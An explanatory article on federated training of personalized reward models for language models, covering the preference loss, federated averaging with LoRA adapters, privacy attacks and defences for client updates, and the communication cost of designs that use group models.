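# Federated personalized reward modeling for language models under communication limits

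## What is a federated personalized reward model?

A reward model is trained on human choices to predict which of two responses to a prompt a person prefers. Developers use reward models in place of human judges to align language models, that is, to make them write what people want, because a reward model can rate far more text than people could read. The usual reward model learns from preference data that one organization has gathered in one place, and it gives everybody the same ratings. In federated personalized reward modeling, many clients (people, devices or institutions that hold their own preference data) train a model together while each keeps its own data, and each client then adapts the model to its own preferences.

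### Learning from pairs

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt x, the response y⁺ that the person preferred, and the response y⁻ that the person rejected. The reward model assigns each response a number, its reward r(x, y). The data record only which response the person preferred, not what either reward should be.

The link between rewards and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It sets the probability that a person picks response A over response B at

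P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change it.

*Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls the signed difference m = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) the reward margin. The prediction is right when m is positive. The loss on a pair, which training is meant to lower, is −log σ(m), the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice.

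Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue, and the model gives a plain answer a reward of 1.2 and a technical answer 0.4. If the person prefers the plain answer, the margin m is 0.8, the probability is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If the person prefers the technical answer, the margin is −0.8, the probability is 0.31, and the loss is about 1.17. Training pushes the margin up in both cases with strength 1 − σ(m), which is 0.69 for the wrong prediction and 0.31 for the right one. At a margin of +5 the strength is less than 0.01, so pairs that the model already predicts correctly by a wide margin have little effect on training.

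Kim and colleagues mostly report accuracy, which depends only on the sign of the margin. Margins of 0.01 and 20 each count as one correct prediction, although their losses differ.

### Scoring one response or choosing between two

Such a model can be either a scalar reward model, which takes the prompt and one response and returns a number, or a binary selector, which takes the prompt and two responses and returns a choice between them. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds its selector from an ordinary language model by restricting the output to "A" or "B". For summaries, the selector's input is a forum post, two summaries of it, and an instruction to name the more precise and concise one with a single letter. A selector could learn to favor whichever response comes first, so Wu and colleagues enter every pair in both orders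 and switch the label to match.

The selector is meant to reduce the load on the client's device. To learn from one pair, a scalar model has to score both responses before it can compute the loss, and the device must keep the intermediate results of both passes in memory until it has computed the weight update. A selector processes the pair in one pass. The difference should be largest when the prompt is long and the responses are short, as with summaries of a long post, because the scalar model has to process the prompt twice.

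Wu and colleagues argue this but don't measure it; their experiments compare the quality of the final language models. Entering each pair in both orders also loses some of the gain, because the selector then needs two passes per pair, each over a longer text. The remaining gain is lower memory use at any one moment, and memory is probably the tighter limit on a phone.

A selector does not strictly produce rewards, but the mathematics is nearly the same. It computes a raw score (a logit) for each option, a for option A and b for option B. The standard conversion into probabilities gives option A a probability of e^a / (e^a + e^b). Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^a gives σ(a − b), which is the Bradley–Terry model with logits in place of rewards. The selector's ordinary training loss is then −log σ(m). Kim and colleagues reuse the selector of Wu and colleagues without changing its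 architecture, and treat the two logits as the two rewards in this way.

Unlike a scalar reward model, a selector does not score each response on its own, because a response's logit depends on the response it is paired with. A selector can also choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Ranking many responses takes more evaluations with a selector, since comparing every pair among four responses takes six comparisons, while a scalar model needs only four scores.

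### One round of federated averaging

Federated averaging, or FedAvg, trains one model on data that stay in many places. A server holds the shared model and coordinates the clients, and training proceeds in rounds. One round goes like this (the numbers are those of Kim and colleagues' simulated clients):

1. The server samples some of the clients, five out of 40.
2. It sends each of them the current shared model.
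3. Each sampled client trains its copy on its own preference pairs for 30 steps, with 16 pairs in each step.
4. Each client returns the changed model. The pairs stay where they are.
5. The server replaces the shared model by the weighted average of the models it got back.

The server averages the clients' models one weight at a time. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 pairs, and return the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 for one weight. If clients count in proportion to their data, the new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.20. If they count equally, it is about 0.23. Proportional averaging gives somebody with thousands of pairs more influence than somebody with a hundred. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) uses proportional averaging, while the basic algorithm in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* (Kim, 2026), a doctoral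 dissertation by the same Kim as in Kim and Cho, counts every returned model equally.

The procedure looks for the single model with the lowest combined loss over all clients. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, write this objective as the sum over clients of the average negative log probability that the model assigns to each client's choices. Each client lowers only its own term for a while, without computing the sum, and averaging keeps the clients' models from drifting apart. With five of 40 clients in each round, a client takes part in about 25 of 200 rounds.

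To save messages, a FedAvg client takes all 30 local steps before reporting to the server. Reporting after every step would take 30 exchanges instead of one.

### Why only adapters travel

Sending a whole language model back and forth means transferring a lot of data. Even Qwen2-0.5B, the small base model in most of Kim and colleagues' experiments, has about half a billion weights. The clients therefore train adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model, and leave the model's own weights unchanged.

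The method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It keeps a weight matrix W fixed, adds a multiple of the product of two thin matrices, BA, and trains only B and A. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it has a million entries. At rank 8, which both Wu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues use in their experiments, B has 1,000 × 8 entries and A has 8 × 1,000, for a total of 16,000, or 1.6% of the number in W. Kim and colleagues attach such pairs to six of the projection matrices in each of the model's 24 layers.

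The server and every client start with the same frozen base model, so "sending the model" in a round means sending only the adapter. Using an adapter reduces the message size and the number of weights to train, but each device still has to store the base model and run it on every pair.

### From the shared model to a personal one

After the last round, the server sends the final shared model to every client. Each client starts from this model, called the initialization, and fine-tunes it on its own pairs without further communication to produce its own reward model. Federated training is the first phase of the workflow, and this fine-tuning, called personalization, is the second.

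A client could skip the first phase and fine-tune the base model using only its own data. Kim and colleagues tried this on their simulated clients with four equally large preference groups. After 80 local steps, the clients predicted 58.05% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The federated phase has to supply what a client cannot learn quickly by itself.

The number of local steps matters because the client's device has to run them. Kim and colleagues report accuracy after 10 and 80 steps on simulated clients, and after 80 and 240 on real annotators. They average accuracy over clients, which helps because each client sets aside only 50 pairs for testing, so one pair changes that client's accuracy by two percentage points.

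Some designs keep several group models on the server instead of one. Each client trains the model that suits it best and later uses it as a starting point. FedBiscuit, the second method of Wu and colleagues, groups clients in this way during training.

A reward model can also be personalized without fine-tuning. In Koo and colleagues' method, each client infers a short vector that summarizes its preferences, and a small network turns this vector into a correction to the selector's two logits. Srewa and colleagues' model takes a group's answers to earlier questions as part of its input and predicts the group's answers to new ones, so its weights don't have to change to serve a group that took no part in training. Both approaches avoid local training steps, but they rely on the shared network having learned how people differ.

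### When clients disagree

Preference heterogeneity means that clients disagree about which response is better, even when they compare the same pair. For example, a schoolchild and a physicist might see the same question with two explanations, one in elementary language and one at PhD level. If the schoolchild picks the elementary explanation and the physicist picks the other, their labels are opposite even though neither made a mistake.

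No single reward model can rank the two explanations correctly for both the child and the physicist. Let m be the reward of the elementary explanation minus that of the PhD-level one. The child's loss is −log σ(m) and the physicist's is −log σ(−m). Their sum is lowest at m = 0, where each loss is log 2, about 0.69. Any other margin ranks the pair correctly for one client and incorrectly for the other, so average accuracy over the two cannot exceed 50% on pairs like this, however long training lasts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of zero gives each explanation a 50% chance of being preferred, so training on two clients with firm, opposite preferences gives the same result as training on two clients who choose at random.

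Ordinary data differences are milder than disagreements over labels. One client may ask about cooking and another about tax law, but they would choose the same response from any given pair. Such differences slow training because each client's local steps pull the model toward its own data, but a single model can still satisfy every client. Kim and colleagues start from this distinction. Training one shared model and fine-tuning it locally was already an established method for clients who agree on labels, but it was unclear whether a single initialization would help clients with opposite labels.

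The literature uses "heterogeneity" both for clients having different topics and for clients disagreeing about the same pair of responses, so it is useful to check which one a dataset contains. For question answering, Wu and colleagues created 200 clients by dividing Reddit questions from 18 subject areas unevenly among them, and treated the answer with more likes as the better one. This gives clients different topics but does nothing to make them disagree about a given pair. Their summarization data come from paid labelers who met from time to time to reach a consensus, and Wu and colleagues conclude that preference heterogeneity "is not critical" there. Kim and colleagues use the same collection of Reddit summaries for their real-world test, with 34 annotators as clients, and describe its preference heterogeneity as genuine. Both descriptions can be partly true, since people who try to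 agree still differ, but strong, systematic opposition is unlikely in these data.

For that, Kim and colleagues built a synthetic dataset. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, wrote two responses to each of about 52,000 prompts. For half of the prompts one response is elementary and the other PhD-level; for the other half one is humorous and the other is not. The 40 simulated clients fall into four preference groups, a preference group being a set of clients who share the same direction of preference:

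| Group | Level | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Elementary | Humorous |
| G2 | Elementary | Non-humorous |
| G3 | PhD-level | Humorous |
| G4 | PhD-level | Non-humorous |

A client in G1 and a client in G4 would disagree on every pair, while clients in G1 and G2 would disagree only about humor. Each of the 40 clients gets 650 prompts of each kind, which uses up the supply of 26,000. No two clients therefore seem to hold the same pair, and the conflict seems to lie in the rule they use to choose. This conflict is very clear-cut, whereas a real reader may well want elementary physics and PhD-level history, with no jokes in either.

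Koo and colleagues study a different conflict, between helpful and harmless responses. For example, one user wants a full answer to a risky question and another would rather the model declined. Their study uses HH-RLHF, a public dataset covering both kinds of preference, in which people made the choices, unlike the simulated clients in G1 to G4.

### Origins

Federated personalized reward models combine older methods. Wu and colleagues credit Christiano and colleagues (2017) with first proposing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which one model learns a reward from human comparisons and a second model is trained to earn that reward. McMahan and colleagues introduced FedAvg the same year.

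Federated methods for preference data appeared in 2024, including FedDPO and FedBis. In FedDPO, part of a benchmark by Ye and colleagues, clients train the language model on their preference pairs without a separate reward model. FedBis, the simpler of two methods by Wu and colleagues, trains one shared selector with FedAvg. Both methods aim to produce a single language model for everyone. In March 2025, Srewa and colleagues introduced a preference predictor that can also serve as a reward model. Their clients are groups of respondents in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, so the model adapts to populations rather than individuals.

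Federated reward models for individual clients are even newer. Kim's dissertation, which the Korean university KAIST approved in December 2025, has a chapter on them. Koo and colleagues, most of them at POSTECH, another Korean university, published their method in May 2026. The paper by Kim, Cho and colleagues, who include Kim's doctoral advisor, followed in August 2026.

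## Why keep preference data with clients, and what do model updates still reveal?

People put private information into prompts. They may paste in a test result and ask what it means, or ask for help with a resignation letter or with doubts about their faith. Their choices between responses also reveal something about them, even when the prompts are bland. If someone keeps picking the simpler explanation, or the one that takes a religious view seriously, whoever holds the data can make a good guess at their schooling or beliefs.

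Wu and colleagues point out that phones can now run small language models, so users can ask questions without a company seeing them. A developer who collected those prompts to train a reward model would remove that privacy.

### What the law requires

Neither the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) nor the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) always requires explicit consent for training on users' private data, although Wu and colleagues write that both do. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six grounds for processing personal data, including consent and a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. Article 9 bans processing data that reveal a person's health, sex life, or religious or political beliefs unless an exception applies, and the exception a developer would most likely need is explicit consent. A large collection of prompts will almost certainly contain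 some data of this kind, so the claim is closer to the truth for preference data than for personal data in general.

The CCPA relies mostly on opting out. A covered business generally doesn't need an adult's permission to collect their data, but it must tell people what it collects and let them stop the sale or sharing of their data and limit the use of sensitive data.

The law can limit sharing data across jurisdictions. Under Chapter V of the GDPR, personal data may leave the European Economic Area only on certain conditions, such as when the European Commission has found that the destination protects data adequately or the parties sign standard contract terms. Kim and colleagues also mention limits of this kind, but the work they cite for them describes OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations, rather than a law.

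These laws still apply to developers who use local training. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, which probably includes a model update if the server can link it to a client and learn something from it. Local training does help developers meet the GDPR's requirement to collect no more data than their purpose requires.

### The alternatives

The law therefore allows some pooling of data, and OpenAssistant pooled data from volunteers. A developer with pooled data can inspect the preference pairs, remove bad ones and retrain at any time. However, the data excludes people who refuse to share, and they probably have the most sensitive prompts. Wu and colleagues say that most users are unwilling to share, though they cite no survey. Storing the data centrally also means that a single breach could expose all of it.

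Paid annotators can judge prompts that the developer supplies, so nobody has to disclose anything private. But the developer then learns what annotators prefer, which may not be what users prefer. Developers also commonly have ChatGPT rank the responses, which has the same problem.

A client that trains alone discloses nothing, but in Kim and colleagues' simulations such clients did only modestly better than guessing. Federated training lets clients learn from each other without sharing their preference pairs. How much privacy this gives them depends on what the server can infer from the model updates they send.

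### What the server can see

The server can compute a client's update by subtracting the model it sent from the model the client returned. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, an update reflects training on 480 preference pairs. If the server weights clients by the size of their data, this also reveals to the server how many pairs each client holds.

Designs with several group models require clients to disclose more. In Wu and colleagues' FedBiscuit, every client periodically reports its average loss under each group model, and the server uses these losses to form the groups. The losses therefore reveal each client's group and how well every other group's preferences would have suited that client. Wu and colleagues promise in their ethics statement that no other client can infer anything about a client's data. They make no such promise about the server, and in their algorithm each client sends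 its trained selector directly to the server.

A server can learn about a client's preferences from the adapter the client returns, without reconstructing any text. Adding the adapter to the base model gives a working predictor of that client's choices. The server can run this predictor on ten pairs of its own, each with a plain and a technical explanation, and see which kind scores higher.

Kim and colleagues did not test whether a server could infer clients' tastes from the models they return, but their results suggest that it often could. On their synthetic data, ten local steps from the finished shared model were enough to predict over 90% of a client's held-out choices, and clients take 30 steps in every round. Models returned late in training would therefore probably reveal most clients' tastes clearly. With real annotators, the same approach predicted only about 62% of choices after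 80 steps, so a server would learn much less from any one update.

### Recovering the text itself

Researchers have also reconstructed training text from updates, using gradient inversion attacks. A model layer receives one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). The attacks work because the gradient, which is the change that training makes to the layer's weights, is built from weighted sums of those vectors. If the text has 50 tokens and the vectors have 1,000 dimensions, the gradient spans a subspace of at most 50 dimensions. An attacker can check every token in the vocabulary and keep those whose vectors lie in that subspace, since a wrong token almost never does. Once the text has 1,000 tokens or more, the subspace can fill all 1,000 dimensions, in which case every token passes the test.

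DAGER, an attack that Petrov and colleagues published in 2024, works this way. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) extends the approach to larger batches. It assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the procedure correctly but studies what it receives. From the combined gradient of 16 film reviews on GPT-J-6B, a language model with six billion weights, SOMP reconstructed text with a ROUGE-L score of 76.4, against 31.6 for DAGER. ROUGE-L measures how much of the original word sequence reappears in order, and 100 is a perfect match. The main tests use the gradient of a single training step, but SOMP also recovered substantial text when clients took several local steps before reporting, as in FedAvg.

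The attacker can also be another client. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who sees only what every participant receives, the shared model before and after a round. The attacker computes the average update, subtracts its own contribution, and searches for sentences that could have produced the remainder. When it confirms a sentence, it subtracts that sentence's effect too, which makes the others easier to find. In one test on short film-review sentences with Pythia-160M, a small language model, the first pass recovered 51 of 128 sentences exactly, and seven more passes brought the total to 100. Every sentence the method accepted was correct. The combined update covered up to 2,048 tokens, well above the model's 768 dimensions, and DAGER recovered no sentence exactly in such settings.

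Two features of these experiments made the attack easier. Most of the texts were short, and recovery was complete up to 48 tokens but fell sharply at 96, where a third of the accepted sentences were wrong. The clients also trained all of the model's weights, including its word embeddings, whose updates show directly which words occurred. Kim and colleagues' clients freeze the embeddings and send only adapters, so the attack would not work on them without changes.

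### Whether adapters protect the text

An adapter update contains far fewer numbers than a full update, which helps protect clients' data. According to *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026), DAGER works on LoRA updates only if the batch has no more tokens than the adapter's rank. At rank 8, which Kim and colleagues used in their experiments, the limit is eight tokens, fewer than a single preference pair contains.

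This protection depends on an honest server. Sami and colleagues consider a server that tampers with the base model before clients download it, so that each column of an adapter matrix picks up the token at a chosen position. One layer can then expose as many tokens as the adapter's rank, and the server uses many layers to expose more. They report recovering both text and images with high fidelity. A client might notice that a tampered model learns badly, but Sami and colleagues argue that few people check a downloaded model or watch the loss while their phone trains overnight.

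Other work on adapters supports this. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the structure of adapters creates new weaknesses. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026), which studies images, concludes that LoRA weakens the signal in the updates but does not by itself prevent leakage.

None of these attacks targeted a reward model. With the published methods, an honest server would find it difficult, it seems, to recover the training text word for word from rank-8 adapters trained on hundreds of pairs. Inferring a client's general preferences looks much easier, and in reward modeling those preferences are a large part of what the client wanted to keep private.

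The finished model can also leak preference data. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) studies membership inference, in which an attacker examines the aligned language model to try to tell whether a particular preference pair was in the training data. The paper argues that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, overfits the pairs more than reinforcement learning does and so exposes them more.

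### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the average of the updates, and secure aggregation gives it their sum without revealing the individual updates. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 2, 5 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts. If A and B agree on 7, A and C on 3, and B and C on 10, then A sends 2 + 7 + 3 = 12, B sends 5 − 7 + 10 = 8, and C sends 1 − 3 − 10 = −12. The server adds these up and gets 8, the correct total, because the random numbers cancel. Real protocols do this for every weight and must also handle clients that drop out partway through.

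Homomorphic encryption serves the same purpose by letting a server add numbers it cannot read. *SHE-LoRA* (2025) applies it to adapters. To save computation, its clients encrypt only the weights they rate as most important and send the rest unencrypted.

With either technique, the server can no longer run one client's model on test pairs. But it still sees the sum of the updates, which is enough for the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues. Secure aggregation also does not protect a client whose update is the only one in the sum.

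### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the output, including the sum and the finished model. A randomized training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighboring datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

A small ε means the output looks almost the same whichever dataset was used, and δ is a small allowance for failure, such as 0.00001. Ignoring δ, an observer who starts out 50% sure which of the two datasets was used can become at most about 73% sure at ε = 1.

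The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on which datasets count as neighboring. In *DP-FedLoRA* (2025), neighboring datasets differ by one sample, and *WinFLoRA* (2026) also defines its guarantee for a single record. User-level differential privacy is stronger because its neighboring datasets differ by all of one client's data.

Preference learning needs user-level differential privacy. One of Kim and colleagues' simulated clients trains on 1,200 pairs, all of which reflect its preferences. If the guarantee covers only single records, ε for the whole client is 1,200 times as large as for one pair. Even a very strict ε of 0.01 per pair would become 12 for the client, and the resulting bound of e^12, about 163,000, is hardly a limit. The guarantee would protect the client's choice on any one pair but not a preference that shows across many pairs, such as a liking for jokes.

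To get user-level privacy, each client shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a fixed bound C, and the server or the clients add random noise in proportion to C. An accounting method then calculates the total ε over all rounds. Noise gives no formal guarantee without the bound. The bound is also not enough by itself, since Shrikanth and colleagues still recovered 100 of 128 sentences when they clipped gradients without adding noise. They recovered none exactly at any noise level they tried.

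An attack that cannot recover a text exactly may still recover much of it, however. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) attacked noisy gradients from Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, using texts of 16 tokens. With a single text, the attack's ROUGE-1 score, which counts shared tokens in any order, fell from 98.8 without noise to 71.1 at the highest noise level they attacked. With eight texts in the batch, it fell from 92.2 to 19.4. In a separate test, training with noise ten times as strong as that highest level barely reduced the model's accuracy, so a developer could add more noise.

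Adapters complicate adding noise because the model uses the product BA of the two thin matrices. Noise on both gives (B + N₁)(A + N₂) = BA + BN₂ + N₁A + N₁N₂, so each noise term is multiplied by a trained matrix or by the other noise term. Wen and Xu (2025), in *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix*, explain that noise on both matrices is amplified, but freezing one of them makes the adapter learn less well. In their method, FedASK, clients send compressed, privacy-protected summaries that the server can use to update both matrices. They report better results than earlier methods at several privacy levels. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) warns more generally that such defenses can keep a model from learning useful information from its data.

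These methods were built for ordinary fine-tuning. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues report results with secure aggregation or differential privacy, so their accuracy figures are for unprotected training. Protection could reduce a reward model's accuracy considerably, because user-level noise has to mask the signal that distinguishes one client from another.

### The privacy cost of groups

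The number of models on the server affects how well secure aggregation hides each client's update. Suppose five clients take part in a round and the server keeps four group models. Each model then receives updates from 5 / 4 = 1.25 clients on average. Secure aggregation must sum the updates for each model separately, and if only one client contributes to a model, the sum is that client's update.

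A sampled client would often be the only one from its group. If the server draws five of 40 clients at random and the four groups are equally large, the chance of this is (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (39 × 38 × 37 × 36), or about one in three. Over the roughly 25 rounds it takes part in, a client would be alone about eight times. Balanced sampling makes this more common. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues draw one client from each of four groups and a fifth from any group. With group models, three of the four sums would each contain a single client's update. However, that experiment trains a single shared model, so its server could add up all five updates without seeing any of them individually.

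Splitting clients into small groups also increases the effect of privacy noise. If user-level privacy requires adding a certain amount of noise to a sum, averaging over five clients divides that noise by five, but a group model with one client gets no reduction. Larger rounds would ease both problems. With 100 clients and four groups, each sum would cover about 25 clients.

Larger rounds do not hide which group a client belongs to, and group membership alone can disclose a preference. On the synthetic data, Kim and colleagues' method recovered the four true groups exactly, so a client's group number reveals whether its data favor elementary explanations and whether they favor jokes. The server can learn what a group number means by running that group's model on a few pairs of responses. With real users, the groups might divide along religious or political lines.

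A client could randomize the group number it reports. With four groups and ε = 1, the standard method has the client report its true group with probability e / (e + 3), or about 48%, so more than half of the clients would train the wrong model. Alternatively, every client could download all four models and return a masked update for each, with zeros for the three it did not train. This would hide from the server which model each client trained, but each client would receive and return four models per round instead of one.

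## What does a round cost, and what does a limit of one model per client rule out?

A client that downloads four models per round instead of one receives four times as much data. How much this matters depends on the models' size and how often the server sends them.

Traffic runs in two directions, from the server to the clients (downloads) and from the clients to the server (uploads). In this section one download means one model sent to one client. If training lasts R rounds with S clients in each, and every participating client receives d models and returns u, then

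total traffic = R × S × (d + u) × m,

where m is the size of one model in bytes. In the longer runs of Kim and colleagues, R is 400 and S is 5. With d = u = 1 that makes 2,000 downloads and 2,000 uploads, and each of the 40 clients takes part in 50 rounds on average.

The one-model limit fixes d and u at one, so each participating client receives one model and returns one model per training round. The server may still keep any number of group models and merge several into one before sending. The limit rules out designs in which a client compares, combines or trains several models within the same round.

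### The size of one message

Only the adapter is transmitted, so m is its size. For a matrix with p inputs and q outputs, a rank-8 adapter has 8 × (p + q) weights. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the matrix shapes. Qwen2-0.5B represents each token by 896 numbers. In each of its 24 layers, 14 query heads share two key-value heads of 64 numbers each, so the key and value matrices each have 128 outputs. The gate and up projections, in the layer's feed-forward network, each widen the 896 numbers to 4,864.

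| Projection | Inputs × outputs | Adapter weights at rank 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 896 × 896 | 14,336 |
| Key | 896 × 128 | 8,192 |
| Value | 896 × 128 | 8,192 |
| Output | 896 × 896 | 14,336 |
| Gate | 896 × 4,864 | 46,080 |
| Up | 896 × 4,864 | 46,080 |
| One layer | | 137,216 |

Over 24 layers this comes to 3,293,184 weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, one message is 6.6 MB. Kim and colleagues train in mixed precision, which often keeps the adapter at 32 bits. Sending it at 32 bits would double the message to 13.2 MB but wouldn't change the ratios below.

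Under the same configuration, the whole model has 494 million weights, with about 136 million in the vocabulary table and 358 million in the 24 layers. That is almost 1 GB at 16 bits, so one adapter is about 1/150 the size of the model. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) lists 0.49 billion weights for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a later version with the same width and the same numbers of layers and heads.

Adapters grow more slowly than the models they attach to. The same recipe on Qwen2-7B gives an adapter with 15.1 million weights, or 30 MB, which is 1/500 the size of the whole model at about 15 GB. A phone is more likely to run one of the two smallest models, which Yang and colleagues designed for portable devices.

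### Is it prohibitive to send every group model?

The simplest way to use K group models is to send all K to every participating client. The client tests them on its own data, then trains and returns only the best one. Each client therefore downloads K times as much as it would with a single model, but uploads the same amount.

Kim's dissertation calls broadcasting all K models in every round "prohibitive" and gives this as the reason for sending one. But the same chapter explains that only the small adapters are transmitted, and four of them total 26 MB, which weakens the argument considerably.

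Suppose a home connection downloads at 20 megabits per second and uploads at 5. One adapter takes 2.6 seconds to download and 10.5 seconds to upload. Four adapters take 10.5 seconds to download, but the client still uploads only one, so the round's total transfer time rises by 60%, from about 13 seconds to 21. With whole models instead of adapters, the transfer time would rise from about 33 minutes to 53, and each client would download 4 GB per round, which seems prohibitive.

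The client also has to download the base model once, unless the device already has it. The base model is about 1 GB, as large as 150 adapters. Over 400 rounds, a client that received all four adapters each time it took part would download about 1.3 GB of adapters, compared with 0.34 GB under the one-model limit. Adding the base model brings the totals to 2.3 GB and 1.3 GB. The difference is trivial for an institution or a home computer but might matter on a metered mobile plan.

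The limit matters more in some other settings:

- With 50 group models, a client would download 329 MB in every round.
- Adapter size is proportional to rank, so at rank 64 each adapter would be 53 MB and four would be 211 MB.
- On a connection of one megabit per second, four rank-8 adapters take three and a half minutes to download, while one takes 53 seconds.
- A server with 1,000 clients per round would send 26 GB per round instead of 6.6 GB.

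None of these describes the experiments in the dissertation, which use three to five group models, rank 8 and five clients per round. At that scale, the one-model limit looks like a reasonable design choice rather than a necessity. It still keeps the comparison fair, because a design with several group models cannot perform better merely by sending more in each round.

### The work of testing K models

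A client that receives K models also has to run them. Kim and colleagues' clients each set aside 50 preference pairs for validation, so testing four models takes 200 forward passes, one per pair for each model. The client needs only one copy of the base model and can swap the adapters in and out, so testing takes little extra memory.

Training takes more computation per pair, because the client must also run a backward pass through the model to work out how to change the adapter. When the base model is frozen, the backward pass takes roughly as much computation as the forward pass. A round of 30 steps with 16 pairs each therefore takes about as much as 960 forward passes, and testing four models adds about a fifth to the client's work in that round. These are rough estimates, since the pairs differ in length and a phone may handle forward and backward passes differently.

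### What a matched cost per round leaves out

Designs that keep to one model per round still have to decide which model each client should get. They do this by reassigning clients every T rounds, when the server sends all K group models to all C clients, including those not training at the time. Each client replies with only K numbers, which add negligible traffic.

Kim and colleagues describe the per-round communication cost of their group designs as matched to that of one shared model, because each client receives exactly one model per round. That is correct for the training rounds, but it leaves out reassignment. Between two reassignments the server sends T × S models for training, and one reassignment sends K × C. The ratio of reassignment traffic to training downloads is therefore

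K·C / (T·S).

With four group models, 40 clients, T = 20 and five clients per round, the server sends 160 models for testing and 100 for training, a ratio of 1.6.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge this overhead, which they give as the number of clients times the number of group models times the number of reassignments, and argue that the better results justify it. The overhead is lower in their experiments because they reassign clients less often. They use three group models for both tasks. For summaries, they use 53 clients, five per round, and reassign every 50 rounds, which gives a ratio of 0.64. For question answering, they use 200 clients, ten per round, and reassign every 100 rounds, which gives 0.60.

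Kim and colleagues' pseudocode makes it possible to count every download in a full run. They compare three designs with group models:

- Hard clustering, their version of FedBiscuit, assigns each client to one group model.
- Soft fusion sends each client a weighted blend of all the group models, which the server mixes beforehand.
- FedGD, their own method, uses group models in the first half of training only, to find the preference groups, and then trains a single shared model.

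The traffic figures in the table below were calculated from the pseudocode, not measured. The calculation assumes 40 clients, five per round (including during warm-up), four group models, T = 20 and 400 rounds. It also assumes that every client is reachable at every reassignment and that no client reuses a model it has already downloaded. The last row is a hypothetical design for comparison. The final column shows the average for one client, at 6.6 MB per adapter.

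| Design | Training | Reassignment | Final models | Total downloads | Per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 2,000 | 0 | 40 | 2,040 | 0.34 GB |
| FedGD | 2,000 | 1,600 | 40 | 3,640 | 0.60 GB |
| Soft fusion | 2,000 | 3,360 | 40 | 5,400 | 0.89 GB |
| Hard clustering | 2,300 | 3,040 | 160 | 5,500 | 0.91 GB |
| All four models every round | 8,000 | 0 | 160 | 8,160 | 1.34 GB |

Each reassignment takes 4 × 40 = 160 downloads. FedGD makes ten reassignments, nine during its first 200 rounds and one at the end of that phase. Soft fusion needs one before training starts, to set the first blends, and then one every 20 rounds, for a total of 21. Hard clustering makes 19, and at the end every client downloads all four group models once more to choose its initialization. Those final downloads are the 160 in the next column.

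Hard clustering's warm-up adds training downloads. The four group models start out identical, so the server first trains each one separately for 20 rounds to give clients a basis for choosing among them. That takes 80 rounds, but the main loop then resumes at round 21, as if only 20 had passed. The pseudocode therefore describes 460 rounds of training, with 2,300 uploads where the other designs have 2,000. Wu and colleagues count the warm-up toward the total number of rounds, and doing the same here would reduce downloads to 4,720. Oddly, Kim and colleagues give soft fusion no warm-up because, they say, the additional rounds would break the matched budget.

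The group designs use 1.8 to 2.7 times as many downloads as one shared model, while sending all four models every round would use four times as many. The one-model limit saves traffic in these experiments, but much less than you would expect from the phrase "one model per round".

Comparing accuracy after 400 rounds gives FedGD more traffic than a single shared model. With FedGD's 3,640 downloads, a single shared model could train for 720 rounds, or for 560 if total traffic, including uploads, were equal. The extra rounds would require more client computation, so neither number is the only right basis for comparison. FedGD also has a disadvantage, since the model it finally delivers trains for only 200 rounds. A fair account of any of these designs would report traffic, client computation and rounds separately.

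### From 40 clients to 10,000

The ratio K·C / (T·S) grows with the number of clients per place in a round. The experiments have eight clients per place, which gives a ratio of 1.6. A service with 10,000 clients that still sampled five per round would have 2,000 per place and a ratio of 400. Sampling 100 per round would lower the ratio to 20, which is still far above the 1.6 in the experiments.

With 10,000 clients, 100 per round and everything else unchanged, one shared model requires 50,000 downloads over 400 rounds, including a final download for every client. FedGD requires 450,000, hard clustering 846,000 and soft fusion 890,000. Those three designs stay within the one-model limit during training, but sending all four group models to every participating client in every round requires 200,000 downloads, less than half as many as any of them.

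The crossing point is easy to find. Leaving aside warm-up and the final models, a design with regular reassignment sends S + K·C/T models per round on average, and the design without the limit sends K·S. Reassignment is cheaper only if

C/S < T·(K − 1)/K.

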